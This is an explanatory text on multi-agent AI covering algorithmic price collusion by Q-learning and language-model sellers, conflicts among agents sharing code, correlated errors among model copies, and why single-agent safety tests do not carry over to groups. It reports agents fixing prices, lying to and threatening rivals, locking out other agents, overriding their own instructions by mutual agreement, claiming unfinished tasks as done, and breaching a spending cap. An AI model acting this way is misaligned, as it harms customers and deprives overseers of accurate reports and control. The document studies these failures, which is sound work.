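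Here pᵢ is seller i's price, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. The table gives one seller's profit per period, (p₁ − 1)q₁, to the nearest whole number.

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.66 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.47** | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| **Charge 1.66** | 20 | 29 | 41 |
| **Charge 1.92** | 12 | 20 | 34 |

If the sellers meet only once, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 1.47, which economists call the competitive price, and each earns 22.29. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.92, and each then earns 33.75. But if one charges 1.92, the other's most profitable price is 1.66, which earns it about 41. A seller that raises its price to 1.92 alone earns only 12. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sellers would prefer high prices, but each has a reason to undercut the other.

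Customers lose more from high prices than the sellers gain. Total sales fall from about 94 units at the competitive price to 73 at the joint-profit price. Customers' benefit is usually measured by consumer surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they did pay. With this demand formula it is 25 ln(w₁ + w₂ + 1), which falls from about 72 to 33, a loss of 39, while the two sellers together gain 23. An agent that is good at finding outcomes its partners like can therefore harm people outside the partnership.

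### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and set new prices every day. A seller who cuts its price to 1.66 gains about 7.4 that day. If the rival then charges 1.47 forever, the seller can do no better than charge 1.47 too, and earns about 11.5 a day less than before. With a discount factor of δ, cutting the price doesn't pay if

33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41.2 + 22.29δ / (1 − δ)

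This holds when δ is at least about 0.39, close to the 40% that Calvano and colleagues give.

Much milder retaliation can be enough to deter a price cut. If δ is 0.95, a single day at 1.47 costs the seller 10.9 in discounted profit, which is more than the 7.4 it gained. But retaliation has to be quick. If the rival takes two days to notice, the seller gains 14.5 from the cut and one day of punishment costs it only 10.3. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that software can make high prices easier to sustain because it detects price cuts and responds faster.

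Sellers can keep prices high in this way without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. However, charging 1.47 every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the theory does not predict whether learning agents will arrive at high prices.

### Q-learning sellers

Calvano and colleagues tested this with pairs of Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the price that maximizes joint profit, and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period. It therefore faced 225 possible situations and had to learn a value for each price in each situation, or 3,375 values in total. The algorithms chose at random at first and experimented less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and treated learning as complete once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for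 100,000 periods.

They measured profit gain as a percentage, with 0% as the competitive level and 100% as the joint maximum. The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. In the setting they studied most closely it was 85%, equivalent to about 32 per period on the scale of the table above.

High profits alone don't show that the algorithms were colluding. The Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma also earned more than they would have at equilibrium, but only because some of their estimates were out of date. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm's price dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut was unprofitable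 in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3% to 4%.

Two further tests support this explanation. Algorithms with no memory, which cannot retaliate, had only modest profit gains. With a discount factor of 0.35, too low for the threat of permanent retaliation to work, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the limited choice of prices could account for much of that.

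### Slow learning, identical algorithms and simple markets

Critics doubt that these results apply to real markets, partly because the algorithms learn very slowly. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods on average, which would take about eight years if they set one price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, and that firms can train their software in simulation before using it.

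Simulated training only partly answers the objection. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The algorithms had learned conventions that worked with one partner, like the self-play teams in Hanabi. They adapted to their new rivals in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but their profits stayed somewhat lower than before.

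Another objection is that the simulated market is too simple. Calvano and colleagues made it more complicated in several ways, one at a time.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Original two-seller market | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs halved | 76% |
| Moderate random changes in demand | 80% |
| Larger random changes in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
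| Identical products | Above 77% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

Collusion weakened but persisted. Random entry and exit weakened it most, because punishments became mild and price cuts were often profitable. The researchers acknowledge that they did not combine these complications, and that a lasting change in one seller's costs could make it hard for a rival to tell an innocent price cut from cheating.

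The harder objection to answer is that both sellers used the same kind of Q-learning, which may have made coordination easier. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other standard learning algorithms in every pairing, with identical products. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners kept prices high even with identical products, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter a great deal.

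Part of the explanation is that low-regret learners approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, and Bichler and colleagues point out that some of these equilibria have high prices. Low swap regret is a stricter standard, which requires that a learner could not have gained much by switching from one of its prices to another every time it charged the first. In this market, two learners with low swap regret end up earning no more than the profit from a single price step.

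One of the exceptions was a pair of sellers using upper confidence bounds, which kept prices near the maximum even though each learned only from its own profits. Each could see the other's price but didn't use it, so high prices can arise without deliberate punishment, perhaps from a failure to learn. These experiments show that automated pricing does not always lead to collusion, but they leave open which algorithms firms will choose and what happens when those algorithms compete for real customers.

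### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence from a real market. German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices.

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, describe four signs of adoption: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to the weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them around the middle of 2017.

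Stations that adopted the software might have become more profitable anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by about 15%.

The pattern across markets suggests that margins rose because competition weakened. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. A monopoly station can also use software to predict demand, so better prediction alone would probably have raised its margin too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow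 a price rise.

This is evidence against the objection that algorithmic collusion happens only in simulations, but the mechanism remains uncertain. The researchers inferred adoption from behaviour and could not see which software each station used. Competing stations may have bought the same product, or different products may have separately learned to retaliate. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the companies involved.

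### Language-model sellers

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models could avoid the long training that Q-learning needs. In their main experiment, two agents using GPT-4 competed for 300 periods in a market like the one above. Each agent received the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

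Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One added a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the warning, profits came close to the joint maximum, and prices sometimes rose above the joint-profit price. With the reminder, the average price in the last 50 periods was 1.69. The average stayed at 1.69 when agents with the reminder were also told that earlier profits were better than later ones, although impatient agents should be less deterred by the threat of retaliation.

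The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the warning about profitability. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, a profit gain of about 43%. They also tested GPT-4 agents as bidders in auctions. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

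To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset earlier runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting, the price fell by an average of 0.038. Each change is about 5% of the difference between the joint-profit price and the unit cost, so concern about price wars is one cause of high prices but probably not the only one.

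The evidence of actual retaliation is weaker than it was for Q-learning. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the warning about profitability lowered its next price by about 1 cent on average. That response is too small to make the cut from 1.92 to 1.66 unprofitable, though an average over ordinary play may miss stronger responses to large cuts. When the researchers paired agents with different instructions, the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival.

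Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use the term whenever learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without human design. Calvano and colleagues also require rewards and punishments that make high prices worth keeping.

Bichler and colleagues found that the way a firm connects a language model to the market can matter as much as the model. In one arrangement, the model saw the full price history, including its rival's prices, and chose one price every period. Two such sellers kept prices high even when their products were identical. In another, the model saw summaries of its own profits and, every 25 periods, set the probability of charging each price. Two of these sellers moved towards competitive prices.

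In mixed pairs, one seller could set a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first seller would then briefly cut its price to win some of them back before raising it again. Prices never settled, but both sellers could keep them above cost. Sellers with different arrangements could therefore keep prices high without following the same rule, which bears on the objection about identical algorithms.

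### When sellers can talk

Real agents may have more ways to communicate than the sellers in these experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

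When the researchers removed the direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it is less clear evidence than the explicit agreement on minimum prices, because competing sellers of identical goods would also match each other's prices, though at a level close to cost. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

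Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. Each agent manages its own vending machine at a shared location and tries to make as much money as it can. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude models lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

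According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to two kinds of training, one in business skills and one in resisting adversarial agents. Training an agent not to be exploited may therefore have taught it to exploit others. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviours disappeared. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, Andon Labs reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs found no deception. The model also made less money, so a company that judged its agents only by profit would have had a reason to prefer the older models.

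The improvement did not last in later models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Breaking a truce may benefit customers if it lowers prices. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it still went on to propose minimum prices and ways to divide up products.

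### Competition law and proposals for agent markets

Competition law mainly targets agreements. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that firms break existing laws if they explicitly agree to fix prices through software, but that in most jurisdictions a firm does not break the law by adopting pricing software on its own. Authorities have focused on communication between competitors because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price. On this view, the private agreement on minimum prices between Anthropic's agents looks much more like an offence than matching public prices does, even if customers pay the same. It is less clear how the law would treat an agreement between agents if their owners knew nothing about it.

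A software supplier that collects data from several competitors can also coordinate their prices. In the US, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, alleging that it helped landlords coordinate to raise rents. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers collusion. Germany's Monopoly Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that liability under Article 101 could extend to outside suppliers of algorithms if evidence of harm grew. It also suggested that firms accused of prohibited conduct could be required to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it.

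In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, warned firms not to blame their software: "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). Even a careful firm may find this standard hard to meet, because asking a model how it will behave may not give a reliable answer. GPT-4 agents kept prices high in experiments by Fish and colleagues, but when the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no.

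Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues propose similar tests during investigations, in simulations that closely resemble the industry concerned. A test would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a competitive seller may also lower its price in response to a price cut. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, after a small forced cut, both algorithms went well below the new price and then returned to the old one. This pattern could be a sign of punishment, since it would make little sense for sellers who were simply competing.

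Given Bichler and colleagues' results, such a test would have to cover the whole setup, including what the model sees and how often it sets prices, not just the model and its instructions. Clark and Ershov also recommend a census of pricing software in petrol markets to show whether competing stations use the same product.

Regulators could also delay sellers' access to competitors' prices. Germany's price-disclosure rules give pricing software the data it needs to detect a price cut and respond at once. A delay would make undercutting more profitable, but if it applied to drivers too, they would find it harder to choose the cheaper station.

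## Language-model agents in a shared workspace

In most of the pricing experiments, agents could affect each other only through prices. Language-model agents that share a workspace have many more ways to do so. One can edit a file that another is about to read, use up the memory on a shared machine, or leave a note that another accepts as fact. These agents usually work for hours without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they don't learn the way Q-learners do. But each agent's behaviour still changes as it reads what the others have done, and this changes the problem the others face.

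### How an agent with fixed weights adapts

A language model chooses each action from its context, the text it has to work with at that moment. This includes its instructions, recent messages, the results of earlier actions and any notes it has saved. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, writes the policy of such an agent as

π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ)

where oₜ is what the agent observes at time t, Cₜ is its context and θ stands for its weights. The weights stay the same while the agent works, but the context changes with every step. To another agent that can't read this context, the policy seems to drift. Like the ticket machine, it is really a constant rule that depends on unseen history. A context can run to thousands of words, so adding it to the state would be of little practical help.

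Agents can adapt quickly through context, and other agents can exploit this. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, much simpler than language models, on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its training games against another learner and the rest against simple opponents defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which opponent they faced. Agents trained on the simple opponents learned to identify their opponent during a game and switch to the best response, without any change to their weights.

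The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate on unequal terms. Freezing an agent's weights therefore does not protect it from opponent shaping. But when two extortionate agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew from the start whom they faced, ended up defecting.

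Language-model agents can also carry changes from one session to the next in saved notes. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents built on various companies' models share a group chat and documents. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it gets too long. This process tends to preserve the agent's conclusions without the doubts attached to them. An agent may later read that it has resolved a problem and act on that, though it was never sure. Other agents can then copy the mistake into their own documents.

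Language models don't always adapt when they should, though. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) tested 540 agents that drew on a resource. For 141 of them, drawing heavily was the only way to stay solvent, and it did not harm anyone else. None of the 540 consistently took the maximum, and between 22% and 32% of the agents that needed to draw heavily became insolvent. Habits from training seem to have outweighed these incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) proposes separating habit from strategy by varying the risks and comparing an agent's choices with the exact best response to fixed partners.

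### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which included the private agreement on minimum prices, also describes a conflict over a shared program. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate machines. All three had instructions to convert the same Python program, on a fourth machine, to another language, with a different target language for each copy. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

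Every model tested soon wrongly treated the other agents' changes to the program as deliberate obstruction. The agents undid each other's work, locked each other out and disguised their own programs, and their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

A simple model shows why such a conflict can escalate even if nobody is hostile. Suppose the three agents reinstall their own versions at random moments, at average rates of a, b and c times an hour. The version in use belongs to whoever acted last, so the first agent's version is in use for a share of the time equal to

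a / (a + b + c)

When all three agents have equal rates, each gets a third. An agent that doubles its rate gets half, and the others fall to a quarter each. If the others then double their rates too, each agent's share returns to a third, but the program changes hands twice as often as it did at first. Each agent has a reason to go faster and a stronger reason to lock the others out.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups: force, when an agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; truce, when all three agreed to a resolution; and unsettled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

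The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic points out that a model that is better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents then accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This settled the conflict peacefully, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

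### Why copies make the same mistakes together

When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked agents in another experiment to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

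Shared defaults may have helped the language-model programs in the kitchen game, where partners had to settle on the same convention. They cause trouble when agents need to make different choices, as with branch names, or when everyone's default is a bad one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Identical agents can still cooperate if the strategy they share is a cooperative one.

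Copies of an agent can also overwhelm a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a similar problem in March 2026. Five agents shared 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the total T was above 20, an agent that requested x received only

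x(20 / T)²

If all five agents request 4 units of computing power, each receives 4. If one raises its request to 8, it receives about 5.6 and the others about 2.8 each. Under this rule, an agent gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others request. But if everyone requests 8, each receives only 2. Huang and colleagues told some agents to prioritize avoiding the limit and others to prioritize their own results. The first group wasted less capacity, but neither group avoided the limit completely. Each agent gains by asking for more under this rule, so the problem would remain even if the agents were built on different models.

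Correlation between copies matters most when people use several agents to check each other. Suppose ten agents each make a mistake 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that six or more are wrong at once is about three in a million. If they always make the same mistakes, that chance is one in twenty. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second case a majority vote doesn't help. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes this kind of shared failure from conformity, in which agents influence each other. Copies can fail together without exchanging a message, because the same input can trigger the same fault in all of them.

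Real copies fall between these extremes, partly because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the average of N agents is about as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent working alone.

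Part of this correlation may come from differences in question difficulty. Suppose agents answer 90% of questions correctly on the easy half of a test and 50% on the hard half. Even if they answer independently, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.19, because all of them do worse on the hard half. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear, depending on what the analyst counts as independent. The source of the correlation matters for deciding whether the models' similarity is to blame, but it matters less to someone who was relying on ten agents to catch each other's mistakes.

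Copies can also change their behaviour together. Unrelated drivers seldom become less patient on the same day, but ten copies that read the same message might all change at once. Most of what an agent working among them had learned would then be out of date.

### Larger teams and shared code

Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted requests to merge their changes into the main version. The share of requests merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models opened 876 and 980 requests but merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them.

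Larger groups make conflicts more likely because the code keeps changing while each agent works. Suppose each of the other agents has a 1% chance of making a conflicting change before an agent finishes its own. An agent would face a conflict about 9% of the time in a group of ten and about 55% of the time in a group of 80.

Newer models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because their agents avoided each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared work. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference. The merge rate measures coordination, not quality, and every model's games were poor, with confusing interfaces and rules that were hard to learn.

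### Deciding whom to believe

An agent that adapts through its context depends on the accuracy of what it reads. Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could detect lies by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. In the route-choosing task, Mythos 5's accuracy as the listener stayed near 85% at higher rates of lying, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

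A second test had the opposite difficulty. Four agents choosing between two job candidates, for example, might all know the same two good things about the first, while each knows a different good thing about the second. Each agent alone would prefer the first candidate, but together they know four good things about the second. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In Anthropic's version, groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

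Making agents more suspicious would improve their results on the first test but could worsen them on the second. An agent that ignores any source contradicting the rest will soon dismiss the lying scout, but it will also dismiss a colleague who has the one fact that matters. Anthropic notes that people handle this problem partly through institutions such as courts and peer review, and that agents don't yet have equivalents.

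Huang and colleagues found that describing an agent as experienced could lead other agents to disregard evidence. Five agents took turns working on a medical treatment plan. The second recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. When the last two agents knew nothing about the third agent's status, the group chose correctly in all ten runs. When their instructions described the third agent as highly experienced, but noted that authorities can be wrong, the group chose incorrectly in all ten.

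The same study's evidence that groups follow a mistaken majority is less convincing. Ten agents judged a false news story, and another agent summarised their views and gave a verdict. It wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs. But in four of those six, more of the agents' judgements were "fake" than "true", so the summariser went against the majority. The apparent authority and popularity of the story's sources may explain the errors better.

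### When coordination helped

Anthropic's most favourable result came from a search for security flaws. The company gave 45 agents their own machines, a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone found 21.

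The group also generated more text, producing 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models generate) compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. It used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, while the independent agents used about 310,000. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core code where the independent agents had instructions to look. Within that code, both used a similar number of tokens per finding. The group's advantage came mainly from searching more widely, though its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, and the group missed nine that the independent agents found.

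In this search, one agent's failure to find a flaw did not spoil another's work. A mathematical proof is more demanding because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 Claude agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Anthropic's early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project.

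Three features of the set-up probably helped. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier proof, so they didn't have to plan everything themselves. Software checked every step, so they didn't have to judge whether each other's work was correct. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. Earlier, when agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs stopped or needed restarting because the machine ran out of memory, storage or processing power. The fantasy game had no comparable test of a contribution's quality, which may be why having a chief executive helped so little there.

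### Open-ended trials and small experiments

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat and saved memory. Four of the agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail, looking for problems that a planned experiment might miss. The agents could edit their own memory files and operating instructions, so a conversation with one person could change how an agent later treated everyone else.

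In one case, a researcher who was not an agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email program and lost access to its mail. In other cases, unsafe practices passed from one agent to another, and agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

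The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. They aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often. They had ignored the software's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people contact an agent. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study is better evidence of how agents handle strangers than of how they behave when left alone with each other.

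Huang and colleagues had more control over their experiments. They studied 15 risks by changing one feature of a group at a time, but they usually repeated each condition only three to ten times. Where they name their models, these are older ones such as GPT-4o.

Some of the contrasts are large enough to be informative despite the small numbers. GPT-4o asked for clarification of ambiguous requests when it worked alone, but never when it worked in a chain of agents. When asked to plan a trip to "Springfield", a name that many towns share, the agents picked one without asking which was meant. A test of mediation is harder to interpret because the mediator also scored the discussion. Three agents with conflicting cultural rules had to plan a festival, and a fourth summarised their discussion and scored how close they were to agreeing. When the fourth agent also suggested compromises, the score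 rose quickly and stayed high in all three runs.

### What copies cannot show about mixed groups

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will presumably not all be Claude models. Its conflict experiment therefore can't show how Mythos 5 would behave with agents that refuse a truce. All three agents must agree to a truce, so when all three are copies of one model, the results don't separate the model's willingness to propose a truce from its willingness to accept one. Five models can form 35 different groups of three, and only five of those groups consist entirely of copies of one model.

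Mixing models reduces the correlation between their errors but doesn't remove it. In the prediction-market study, the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40 when the agents used different models, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters instead of 1.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which are from three different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company make more similar mistakes, and so do more accurate models, so the correlation may not fall as models improve.

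Interaction can make agents even more alike. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents that reviewed code, job applications and scientific papers over several rounds. The agents' scores moved closer together and towards the ends of the scale, and became harder to change. In the hiring task, one agent with biased instructions influenced the others, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. Groups that mixed models had the same problems.

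Mixed groups can also lack the shared habits that help copies of one model work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compared six mixed teams with teams of copies. All six coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although most did better on basic tasks. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), groups of agents tried to agree on a word. Groups made up only of copies of the model Yi always agreed. But when two Yi agents joined eight agents built on other models, the eight settled on one word and the two on another, under three rules for who talked to whom.

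A mixture of models may also contain less variety than it seems to. In *Same Method, Different Task*, 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all the Llama agents were of the same type, which cooperated but withdrew under certain conditions. Human groups also include free riders, who take advantage of others' contributions, though the human data came from a different game. A group of all three models would still have contained almost no free riders, so it would not have tested how the agents cope with one.

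## Why testing one agent does not establish the safety of many

A safety test measures an agent's behaviour only with the partners in the test. If a company runs 3,000 independent test episodes without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes with those partners. To conclude that the agent will also be safe with new partners, the company has to assume that they will behave like the old ones, or that any differences won't affect safety.

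### How far a test result carries over

An agent's chance of failure depends on its own policy πᵢ and on the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ. A test estimates that chance for one choice of π₋ᵢ. The company can freeze πᵢ after the test, but it usually cannot control π₋ᵢ.

Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that the new partners do something the test partners would not have done. The chance that this never happens in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The share of episodes that can unfold differently is therefore up to

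1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If every difference between test and real episodes led to a failure, an agent that failed in one test episode in 1,000 could fail in nearly two-thirds of real ones. This possible failure rate rises with the length of the task.

| Chance of a different action at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

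This worst case is often far too pessimistic. Many differences have no effect on safety, such as a driver stopping ten metres further back from the bridge. If harm is possible at only one of the 100 steps, and earlier differences have no lasting effect, at most 1% of episodes change in a way that affects safety. The calculation also spreads the differences evenly. If one partner in 100 behaves differently throughout and the rest never do, only 1% of episodes with a single partner change.

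Later steps can also correct an error. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated several kinds of office work with language-model agents. In one workflow, agents passed along information about a customer's discount, and errors appeared in 96 cases. The workflow caught 60 of them before they reached the customer. But a company can't count on such corrections. In another workflow, a specialist agent disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the agent that relayed its answers passed on 70 of those disclosures.

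The 1% may be too low if the partner adapts. The adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs steered games into positions that ordinary opponents rarely reach.

### Permitted credits and a broken cap

Even if the partners never change, a group can break a rule that each member seems to follow. Ma and colleagues simulated a customer service department with five agents, which handled support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent could issue credits up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviewed larger requests. The company also capped total credits at $40 per customer. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents broke this cap with credits that were each within the issuing agent's limit. Checking each credit against that limit would not have revealed the problem.

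The failure occurred with all ten models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agents broke the cap in two of six runs, and with five other models they broke it in all six. The agents could look up earlier payments, so they could have prevented some of these failures by checking more carefully. They checked less often and paid out more when they were under stronger pressure to perform. Ma and colleagues designed the simulations to expose such problems, so the results don't show how often they would occur in real companies.

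Single-agent records are even less informative when agents react to the same events. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each with permission to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Suppose each agent places a full order on 2% of days. If the agents decide independently, they exceed the company's limit about one day in 2,000. If they all respond to the same price alert, they exceed it one day in 50 and spend $2.5 million each time, even though each agent's record looks the same as it would if they decided independently.

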